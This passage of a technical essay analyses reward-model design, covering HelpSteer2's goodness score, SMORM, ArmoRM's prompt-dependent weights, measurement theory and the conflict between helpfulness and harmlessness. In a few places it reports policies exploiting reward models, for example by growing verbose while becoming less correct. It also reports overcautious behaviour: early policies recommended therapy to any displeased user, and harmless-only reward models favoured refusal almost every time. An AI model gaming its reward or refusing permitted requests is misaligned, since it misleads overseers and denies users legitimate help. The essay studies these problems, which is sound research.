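The agreement figures suggest that annotators did conflate helpfulness with correctness. If single ratings agree at 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of 0.92 by the formula for Cronbach's alpha. With independent errors, average helpfulness and average correctness could then correlate at 0.92 at most, even if the two properties were identical. The observed correlation is 0.943, so an annotator who overrated a response's correctness must have tended to overrate its helpfulness as well, as a halo effect would produce. The difference is small, and kappa is only roughly equivalent to a correlation. But Wang and colleagues had already removed the annotators who disagreed most, which inflates agreement, so the true maximum is probably below 0.92.

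### Why coherence seemed to matter less

Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.635 in the first HelpSteer and at 0.498 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence can't account for much of the difference in helpfulness.

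A regression slope, which is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations, takes these spreads into account:

| One-point difference in | Goes with a difference in | First HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Helpfulness | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Helpfulness | Coherence | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On the formative reading, the first row matters, because this reading treats coherence as a cause. A lapse in coherence went with at least as large a loss of helpfulness as before, but there were fewer lapses. On the reflective reading, the second row matters, and coherence has become a much poorer indicator, because a scale on which most responses score near the top can't register further improvements in quality. If a developer then deleted coherence as a weak item, the score would no longer penalise the occasional incoherent answer.

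The slopes are only a rough guide, because neither row holds correctness fixed and the datasets also differ in their prompts and number of annotators. The slope for verbosity fell from 0.27 to 0.10 in HelpSteer2, but the slope for complexity rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.33. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' conclusion that both attributes influenced annotators less in HelpSteer2.

### The goodness score

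To train a policy, Wang and colleagues needed one number per response. Their reward model predicts all five ratings, and they combined three of the predictions into what they call a goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95. One rated 4, 3 and 4 gets 2.6 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.80. The less helpful response wins, even though annotators were supposed to treat helpfulness as overall quality. Ratings of 3, 4 and 4 do occur. The guidelines give them to a response that answers a yes-or-no question with the full sentence "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." (A plain "No" gets 4 on all three.)

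In form this is a composite with no ζ, and it counts overall helpfulness beside its own parts. Suppose that annotators arrive at helpfulness by taking 0.9 of the correctness rating and 0.1 of the coherence rating. Substituting this into the formula gives

goodness = 1.385 × correctness + 0.515 × coherence

Correctness then counts 2.7 times as much as coherence, compared with 1.8 times under the published weights. Determining the effective weights requires knowing how annotators form their overall judgment.

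Counting both helpfulness and correctness makes more sense on the reflective reading, because two noisy measurements of the same quality estimate it better than one. But a statistician estimating a common factor would weight each rating by its loading divided by its error variance. If the correlations with helpfulness serve as loadings, a point of coherence should get about 15 percent of the weight of a point of correctness, whereas it gets 56 percent in the goodness score.

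Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench, rather than deriving them from either kind of theory. Bollen and Bauldry point out that the weights of such a composite depend on the outcome a researcher fits them to, so another benchmark could easily have produced different ones. RewardBench averages accuracy over four categories, one of which consists of mathematics and code, whereas HelpSteer2 leaves out prompts that need coding skills because its annotators lacked them.

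The choice of weights makes little difference in HelpSteer2. If correctness and coherence correlate at 0.47, the goodness score correlates at about 0.98 with the helpfulness rating alone. Weights matter far more for attributes that conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

Verbosity and complexity have no weight in the sum. Wang and colleagues argue that rating verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. They also tried SteerLM, a way of training a policy that needs no weights. The policy learns to write responses with whatever ratings the developer requests, and they requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum can't express a preference for a middle value, because each extra point on an attribute must always help or always hurt. The best SteerLM policy scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench,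 a test of multi-part conversations, against 8.13 for a policy trained with PPO on the goodness score.

PPO on the goodness score also lowered the policy's result on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness has the largest weight in the sum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. The weights alone can't explain the drop, because another policy reached 0.63 after training on pairs selected using the same score. PPO raises a prediction of how annotators would rate correctness, and the answers may not become more correct, even if a developer is content to define goodness as the sum.

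A composite also leaves out whatever its makers didn't rate. In the benchmark *PersonaFeedback* (2025), people choose between answers according to how well each suits a particular user. The paper used a reward model to estimate the five HelpSteer2 attributes for each answer and found little correlation between any of them and being chosen. The test is crude because it pools answers to different prompts, and differences between prompts can hide the difference within a pair. Still, how well an answer suits the person asking is a plausible candidate for the missing ζ.

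### Ratings and choices on the same responses

After rating both responses to a prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators also said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. NVIDIA released these choices a few months after the ratings, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used them in *HelpSteer2-Preference* for what they call the first comparison of the two kinds of training on matched data.

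The direction and strength of these preferences correlated at 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings. We would expect such agreement between two indicators of the same quality, but it is partly due to annotators being consistent with themselves, since the same people had given the ratings just before. Annotators also made finer distinctions in their preferences than in their ratings, consistently preferring one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

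The instructions for choosing between responses also contain an aggregation rule. Annotators had to prioritise instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and settle trade-offs in favour of the higher priority. The goodness score is compensatory, so a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another. Suppose two responses are equally helpful, but the first is rated 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and the second 3 and 4. The second scores 0.1 higher on goodness, because two points of coherence outweigh one of correctness. An annotator who followed the priorities would choose the first. The annotators' choices are therefore weaker evidence of people's spontaneous sense of quality than they appear, because the dataset's designers had already decided what should count and in what order.

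Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes, combined in a weighted sum | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
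| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |
| Choices with strength first, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

With 2,985 comparisons, chance can move an accuracy near 93 percent by about half a point, so most of these gaps are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and choices work about equally well, as long as training uses all the information in them, including strength of preference. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score gap reflects how reliably people choose, and the preference strengths add some information about how much better the winner is.

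The five-attribute model didn't beat the model trained on helpfulness alone, even though it had the advantage of weights chosen by searching on RewardBench itself. For each attribute, the researchers tried every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations in all. The result is consistent with both readings. Helpfulness may be the common cause, with the other ratings as weaker measurements of it, or it may be an index that annotators have already computed, in which case a second weighting adds nothing.

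Another advantage of ratings is that they can fix the level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, but only if annotators apply that label equally strictly to a poem and to an answer about tax. In contrast, the best model trained on choices gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

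### One network for both

Ratings and choices can also train a single network at the same time. SMORM, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, puts two heads on one language model. One head outputs a single score and learns from choices through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other outputs a score for each attribute and learns from ratings through a squared-error loss. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of data shape the features that the heads share.

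The theoretical link between the losses starts from the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so

error in the predicted probability ≤ ¼ × error in the score gap

If a model's estimate of the score gap between two responses is off by 0.4, the predicted chance that one response wins is off by at most 0.10. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate preferences, but the converse is false, because preferences don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt. The bound also applies to only one score at a time, so it gives no reason to expect accurate verbosity ratings to improve predictions of people's choices.

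A theorem supplies the connection between the heads. Let r_s be the score from the choice head and r_m the average of the attribute scores. After ideal training,

r_m ≥ c r_s − ε

where ε is a constant and c grows with the total covariance between the attributes and the choice score. Zhang and colleagues assume that this total isn't negative, on the grounds that better responses tend to be better in several respects. The reflective model implies something of the kind for any set of positively loaded indicators. The formative model merely permits it, and with components that pull against the overall preference, c could be zero and the guarantee empty.

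Even when c is positive, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the attribute average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a choice score of 4 has an average of at least 1, and one with a choice score of 2 has an average of at least 0. The actual averages could be 1.2 for the first response and 3 for the second, which reverses their order. A second theorem holds that joint training makes both heads more accurate, because each dataset carries information about the shared parameters. It applies in the limit of unlimited data and assumes that one set of ideal features serves both tasks.

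The attribute head gained most in the experiments. A reward model built on Mistral-7B, an open language model, and trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings reached 66.0 percent on RewardBench when Zhang and colleagues averaged its attribute scores. Adding 40,000 choices from another dataset raised this to 79.9 percent, though part of the gain may come from the extra data. In a test without new data, Zhang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's own ratings into choices, and a smaller model improved from 51.3 to 56.8 percent, where chance is 50. Adding HelpSteer2's ratings to the 40,000 choices also improved the choice head of a 2-billion-parameter model, from 64.2 to 71.0 percent.

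Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether joint training stops policies from exploiting the reward model. They ran PPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and treated a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model's score as the true quality. With a reward model trained only on choices, the policy's responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With SMORM's choice head as the reward, all five attributes and the separate model's score rose.

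The attribute scores in that comparison came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares its features with the score the policy was trained to raise, so a flaw in those features could distort both scores. In a more independent check with GPT-4o as the judge, the SMORM-trained policy beat the ordinary one in 75.7 percent of comparisons in one setting, but the judge's instructions included level of detail as a consideration, which may favour longer answers. The trained models were all small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The benefit also depends on the balance between the losses, since either head could perform slightly worse than its separately trained counterpart when the other's loss dominated.

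Averaging the attribute scores gives verbosity and complexity the same weight as correctness. Zhang and colleagues show the problem with this on pairs of responses that share a style but differ in a key piece of information. Both responses in such a pair should get about the same complexity score, but when a model was trained only on ratings, the differences in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. This noise could change which response scored higher overall. Joint training cut the variance for complexity to 0.11. For their comparison with larger models, they replaced the plain average with weights set by a small extra network, a technique from the reward model ArmoRM. Their 7-billion-parameter model then reached 89.0 percent on RewardBench, just above the 88.8 percent of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model with fixed weights.

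## ArmoRM: nineteen attributes with weights that change by prompt

HelpSteer2's goodness score uses the same attribute weights for every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer and much less when a student needs help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), scores nineteen attributes and computes a new set of weights for each prompt.

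### From nineteen ratings to one score

The largest part of ArmoRM is its backbone, the network that turns a prompt and a response into a list of internal features. Wang and colleagues took the backbone from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They froze the backbone, so its features stayed as they were after training on overall choices.

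On top of the backbone they put a linear layer with nineteen outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the features and predicts one kind of rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings come from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
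| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | Safety |
| Prometheus, Capybara, OpenOrca | One general rating each |

The eighth dataset, on mathematics, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. No response has all nineteen ratings, so the regression uses whichever ratings each response has. Helpfulness appears twice because Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes separate when different judges had rated them under different rubrics. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Several of the nineteen attributes are overall judgments, so ArmoRM, like the goodness score, counts overall quality alongside the specific qualities that make it up.

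The last part is the gating network, a small neural network that receives the backbone's features for the prompt alone. It outputs nineteen weights, none of them negative, which sum to 1. The reward score is

R(x, y) = Σ g_k(x) r_k(x, y)

where r_k is the score for attribute k and g_k is its weight. Most attribute scores correlated highly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They then trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million pairs of responses from ten datasets, keeping the backbone and the linear layer frozen. Ratings therefore determine the attribute scores, and pairwise choices determine the weights.

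### Gains over the Bradley–Terry model

ArmoRM beat the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone on RewardBench, mostly on reasoning and on the harder chat prompts:

| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry model (%) | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

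GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as an AI judge, scored 84.2 overall, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, with 340 billion parameters, scored 89.3. (The 92.0 percent that NVIDIA reported for the same model leaves out the prior sets. On that basis ArmoRM gets 90.8.)

A little algebra shows where the gains can come from. Every attribute score is a weighted sum of the same features f, so the total is one too:

R(x, y) = w(x) · f(x, y), where w(x) = Σ g_k(x) w_k

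and w_k is the list of feature weights for attribute k. The Bradley–Terry model computes w · f with the same w for every prompt. ArmoRM lets w change with the prompt, within the range that its nineteen attributes allow.

Developers had trained the backbone to produce one number, the Bradley–Terry score s, but its features also distinguished responses in ways that s missed. If the features had contained only s, each attribute score would have the form a_k s + b_k, and the total for a given prompt would be s times one constant plus another. As long as the first constant was positive, the higher-scoring of two responses would be the same as before, whatever the weights, and ArmoRM could not have gained 10.9 points on reasoning.

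It is less clear that prompt-dependent weights explain ArmoRM's performance, because Wang and colleagues report no result for the same nineteen scores with fixed weights. The gating network also learned from a large collection of choices, including judgments of mathematical solutions, and a single new w fitted to those choices might have done nearly as well.

Later models overtook ArmoRM on RewardBench. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and then its choices, scored 93.7 percent against ArmoRM's 90.8. Later work also casts doubt on the benchmark. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. The reward models' RewardBench accuracy correlated at only 0.34 with an automatic judge's estimate of how often people would prefer the resulting policy's answers. With ten models,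 this correlation could easily be chance. (RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that tests for subtle errors and the influence of style, correlated at 0.78.) None of the ten was an ArmoRM model, but the result makes a 5.4-point gain on RewardBench hard to interpret.

### The same attribute scores under two prompts

Take three of the nineteen attributes and invent some weights. One prompt asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the gating network gives safety 0.8, correctness 0.1 and instruction-following 0.1. Another asks for the solution to an equation, and the weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each prompt has two responses, A and B, and the attribute scores happen to be the same in both cases:

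| | Safety | Correctness | Instruction-following | Total, cleaning prompt | Total, equation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.565 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

A ranks higher on the cleaning prompt and B on the equation, and both rankings seem sensible. But do the 0.87 and the 0.83 measure the same thing?

Response quality could be a single property even if safety contributes more to it on some prompts than on others. Similarly, a degree may add more to a person's social standing in one country than in another, even if social standing means the same in both. Bollen and Bauldry allow for this in causal models, noting that a component might affect a latent variable differently for men and women. Researchers can test for this by estimating the effects separately for each group. With weights that depend on the prompt x, the formative equation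 becomes η = Σ γ_j(x) a_j + ζ.

If the total is only a composite, the 0.87 and the 0.83 are not comparable. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that changing a composite's components or their weights changes its meaning. The 0.87 is then mostly a safety index, and the 0.83 is mostly a correctness index. Comparing them would be like comparing one person's income with another's schooling because both figures appear in an index of status.

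This doesn't matter when choosing between two answers to the same prompt, but it does when a developer averages reward scores over a mixed set of prompts to find out whether a policy has improved. An average increase of 0.05 could come from safer answers on some prompts, more accurate answers on others, or both.

### Can the outcome change the meaning?

Methodologists were having a version of this argument long before reward models. In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) warn of interpretational confounding, in which the data give a latent variable a different meaning from the one the researcher intended. They consider formative measurement especially prone to this problem and advise researchers to use reflective measures whenever possible.

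A researcher can't estimate the weights from the components alone and has to bring in an outcome. The estimates will then give more weight to the components that predict that outcome.

Suppose correctness and warmth are uncorrelated and have equal spreads. Experts' overall ratings follow 0.8 × correctness + 0.1 × warmth, while ordinary users' ratings follow 0.4 × correctness + 0.6 × warmth. One team fits its weights to the experts' ratings, another to the users', and both call the result "response quality". The two scores correlate at 0.65. Both teams use the same responses and attribute scores, so the difference comes entirely from which ratings they fit.

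Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replies that the fault lies in such a model, and that reflective models can have the same problem. In the example, the unequal ratios of 8 to 1 and 2 to 3 rule out a single latent quality behind both groups' ratings, as they would in a MIMIC model, so the researcher should drop that assumption. This check requires at least two outcomes, because with only one, a wrong model can fit perfectly well and the error will go unnoticed.

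Bollen and Bauldry think the two sides were partly talking about different things, with Howell and colleagues discussing the weights of composites and Bollen discussing the effects of causal indicators.

Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can*, accept Bollen's point about misspecified models but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a latent variable's effects can identify it because it is their common cause, but its causes can't, and they add nothing to the measurement once a researcher has suitable effects. They also argue that an outcome isn't suitable just because it is convenient. In their example, a researcher wants to know how time spent with other people affects friendship and well-being. To estimate the model, the researcher has to assume that friendship and well-being are related only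 through social time, which is very unlikely. The latent variable then becomes whatever the two outcomes have in common.

For ArmoRM, this means that all the measurements are pairwise choices, and the nineteen attributes only predict those choices. The predictions are still useful because a policy in training generates millions of responses that no annotator will see.

### Abandoning formative measurement, or defending part of it

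Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that researchers should abandon formative models, which he and Bagozzi had earlier treated as potentially viable. One of his objections is that formative scores are ambiguous. Survey designers would reject a question that asked for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues, because nobody could tell what the answer referred to. Edwards sees the same problem when a researcher collects three separate answers and merges them into one number.

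Knowing the weights doesn't fully remove the ambiguity, because the variance of the total also depends on how much each component varies. For two uncorrelated components with no ζ,

Var(η) = γ_1² Var(a_1) + γ_2² Var(a_2)

Suppose safety and correctness each have a weight of 0.5 on an arithmetic prompt. Nearly every response is safe, so safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.2 for correctness. Correctness then contributes a hundred times as much variance to the overall score as safety does, but a developer who looked only at the weights would conclude that the two mattered equally.

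Edwards also objects that formative models treat scores as error-free, and that a construct can't be the effect of its own parts because a cause and its effect must be distinct. He recommends measuring each facet with several reflective indicators, and also measuring the overall property directly if one exists. If the property is nothing more than its facets, he recommends dropping it and studying the facets separately.

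*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven such criticisms. It argues that critics often confuse causal-formative indicators, which are causes of a latent variable, with the components of a composite. It also argues that critics present problems common to all indicators, such as measurement error, as if they were specific to causal ones. The paper's subtitle calls it a minority report, and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* lists it as one of the few exceptions to a general rejection of formative measurement.

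Their defence doesn't automatically apply to ArmoRM, because its total is an exact sum with no ζ, which makes it a composite in form. For the defence to apply, a developer would have to argue that the attributes affect a separate quality, that annotators' choices reflect this quality, and that the gating network estimates the attributes' effects on it.

### Which objections apply to the gating weights

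Interpretational confounding is a serious problem here, because the kind of prompt and the kind of outcome change together. Of the ten preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and PRM-Phase-2 concerns the correctness of steps in mathematical solutions. The gating network may learn to weight safety heavily on dangerous prompts because safety matters more to the quality of those answers, or because the people who judged them had instructions to look for harm, and both explanations predict the same weights.

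A developer could separate them by collecting new choices on both kinds of prompt from the same annotators, with the same instructions, and retraining the gating network. If the weights stayed roughly the same, they would look more like estimates of real effects. Even then, individual weights would be hard to compare. The two helpfulness scores probably overlap, for example, and training could shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the total.

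Edwards's point about error also applies here. Suppose annotators choose between mathematical solutions only by correctness, but correctness is hard to predict from the frozen features. How well a solution explains its steps is easier to predict and tends to correlate with correctness. Training will then move weight from correctness to explanation, because that predicts the annotators' choices better. The weight on explanation would help rank existing solutions, but a policy trained on the score could increase its score by explaining wrong answers well.

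When annotators' choices on some kind of prompt are nearly random, the Bradley–Terry loss is lower when score gaps are small. The gating network can't shrink the gaps by lowering every weight, because the weights must sum to 1, but it can shift weight to an attribute that hardly varies between responses. A high safety weight on a poetry prompt might therefore reflect only annotators' disagreement about poems.

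The identification problem doesn't count against ArmoRM as it does against an isolated formative equation, because the choices supply the outcome that the attributes lack. It also doesn't matter whether the nineteen scores correlate. Correlation would be weak evidence of a single quality in the responses, because all nineteen scores come from backbone features that developers had trained to predict overall preference, and the backbone could produce a halo effect of its own.

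Wang and colleagues also want developers to be able to adjust the weights. In their example, a score depends 40 percent on helpfulness and 60 percent on length, and a developer could make it depend on helpfulness alone. If the score is a composite, the developer is choosing a different definition of a good response. If the weights estimate how attributes affect a real quality, changing them by hand needs a justification, such as evidence that annotators overrate long answers. Wang and colleagues call the preference for length a bias, so they seem to have a real quality in mind.

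### Do the attribute scores match their names?

All of this assumes that an output labelled "correctness" responds to correctness. Wang and colleagues tested only the total score on RewardBench, and they had to remove strong correlations with verbosity, which is a reason for caution. Huo and colleagues' benchmark, MRMBench, provides some indirect evidence about what reward models' features contain.

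It covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each one, Huo and colleagues freeze a reward model, take its features for a prompt and response, and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". The training sets contain about 10,000 to 15,000 responses, and the test sets about 1,000. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from HelpSteer. An easy version has two labels per dimension and a hard version has three.

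On the easy version, the best average in their main comparison was 79.6 percent, for a reward model called GPM. A baseline reward model built on the same language model got 75.2. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models do capture human preferences, but that none ranks high on every dimension at once. These are the easy-version accuracies for GPM and two other models, one of which, FsfairX, is built on Llama-3 like ArmoRM:

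| Dimension | RM-Gemma-2B (%) | FsfairX (%) | GPM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

The figures for RM-Gemma-2B look suspicious. UltraRM, an unrelated model with 13 billion parameters, has the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, though five of them appear under different dimensions, perhaps because of an error in the table. Most likely, both probes gave every response the same label, so each accuracy is just the share of responses in the test set with that label. If so, GPM clearly beats always giving the same label only on harmlessness.

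That wouldn't prove that the features lack the other attributes. Huo and colleagues partly balanced the training labels, so 58 percent of the training responses count as helpful, while about 72 percent of the test responses seem to. A probe can lose accuracy from such a shift and still tend to rank helpful responses above unhelpful ones, but accuracy alone is little evidence that it does.

Huo and colleagues also support the benchmark by reporting that, across their ten reward models, accuracy on each dimension of the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how well the resulting policies did on that dimension. But the ten models differed mainly in size and in how much preference data they were trained on. More data could improve every probe and every policy at once, so the correlations don't show that the correctness probe, for example, measures correctness in particular.

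A probe also can't show which features a reward score depends on. Huo and colleagues try to find out by measuring how close a response's features lie to clusters of labelled examples. A question about making a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness clusters, and they infer that the reward relies on harmlessness. But those clusters come from a safety dataset, so the closeness may only reflect similar topics. The method is still useful for training a policy. Ignoring responses far from every cluster raised the policy's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 percent, while ignoring the same number at random lowered it to 54.3.

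ArmoRM itself appears in an extension of the benchmark to fairness and ethics, which uses labels from GPT-4o. It scored 77.6 percent on fairness and 73.8 percent on ethics, in the middle or lower half of eight models. Because the probes read the features directly, these results don't test the nineteen attribute scores or the gating network. To test the attribute scores, a developer could insert a factual error into a response, change nothing else, and see whether the correctness score falls further than the other eighteen.

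## Helpfulness and harmlessness: attributes that conflict

The more helpful response to a request can also be the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns about the law, while the other gives a full, well-organised answer. Their ranking depends on the weights given to helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943, so almost any weights on those two attributes would have ranked the responses in the same order.

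### What a negative correlation rules out

Two attributes that both rise with a single quality should correlate positively. A reliable negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore evidence against treating both as reflective indicators of response quality.

A single latent variable could still explain a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness if harmlessness had a negative loading, but that variable would be something like compliance. The more fully a response does what a dangerous request asks, the more helpful and the less harmless it is. A third attribute could rule out even this kind of common cause. With one common cause and independent errors, the product of the three correlations is λ_1² λ_2² λ_3², which can't be negative. If politeness correlated positively with both helpfulness and harmlessness while those two correlated negatively with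 each other, no single cause could account for all three. The formative model allows any of these patterns.

The sign of the correlation also depends on the prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives example answers scored by separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Across five answers to a request for insulting jokes to use at a comedy roast, the two scores correlate at −0.96. Across five answers that accept an invitation to go out for pizza, they correlate at 0.77. This excludes a sixth answer, which declined to discuss pizza in a professional setting and scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. These examples are too few to establish typical values, but the contrast makes sense, because refusing an innocent request gains little safety and a bigoted answer to one is both less helpful and more harmful.

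The conflict can disappear when researchers pool many prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, reports no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and annotators' safety labels. But the overall level of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt, so differences between prompts could hide a conflict within each prompt.

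### Anthropic's two sets of judgments

Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks for its 2022 dataset. Crowdworkers either asked for help and chose the more helpful response, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

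Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments or only on harmlessness judgments did much worse than chance on the other kind. Accuracy would have been about 50 percent if the two were unrelated, so whatever earned a response a high score in one task tended to count against it in the other. But the prompts also differed, and a model that has learned to favour full answers to ordinary questions will also favour them when someone asks for help with a bank robbery.

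Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets produced usable reward models, but many early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had trained too hard on harmlessness, which a policy can achieve simply by refusing, and not hard enough on helpfulness. Because crowdworkers had picked the worse response in the harmlessness task, the data also contained little guidance on how to handle a harmful request well.

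The conflict affected larger models less. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

### Neurons for each objective

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for this conflict inside reward models. They used Anthropic's data to train helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models from each of six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 54 reward models.

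A neuron is a unit in the network whose activation, a number, depends on the text it processes. For each reward model, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged every neuron's activation over data for that model's objective and selected the top 10 percent. They then set those neurons' activations to zero and tested the model again. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were roughly these:

| Reward model | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks |
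|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | −7 | +5 |
| Harmless-only | +1 | −13 |
| Mixed | −6 | −13 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for each objective also hold back the other one. Their results on XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that merely sound dangerous, suggest a simpler explanation:

| Reward model | Should refuse: before → after (%) | Should answer: before → after (%) |
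|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 |
| Harmless-only | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 |
| Mixed | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 |

The harmless-only model favoured refusal almost every time, so it was nearly always wrong when it should have favoured an answer. Any damage that made its choices more random would have raised its accuracy in those cases. In both single-objective models, accuracy moved towards 50 percent on almost every task with two candidate responses, and the scores shrank towards zero. The evidence for real suppression would be stronger if accuracy on the opposing tasks had risen clearly above 50 percent.

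The evidence about shared neurons is more informative. The sets of neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. When Tanwar and Atanasova removed the shared neurons from the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that difference in size is probably not enough to explain the gap.

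They also copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They counted +1 when the two substitutions moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry conflicting information. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

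The XSTest results before the removal matter most for anyone who has to use a single mixed score. The mixed model did worse than the better specialist on each kind of request, but it averaged 75 percent across both kinds, compared with about 52 percent for each specialist. Unlike either specialist, it had learned something about when to refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models kept only about 60 percent of the correct choices that at least one specialist had made. That standard is very hard to meet, because when one specialist nearly always favours refusal and the other nearly always favours answering, at least one of them will be right in almost every case.

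The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even when they ranked responses correctly. A developer who sees a middling score can't tell whether the response is harmless but not very useful, or useful but somewhat harmful. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that larger models might separate the objectives better.

### When weights matter

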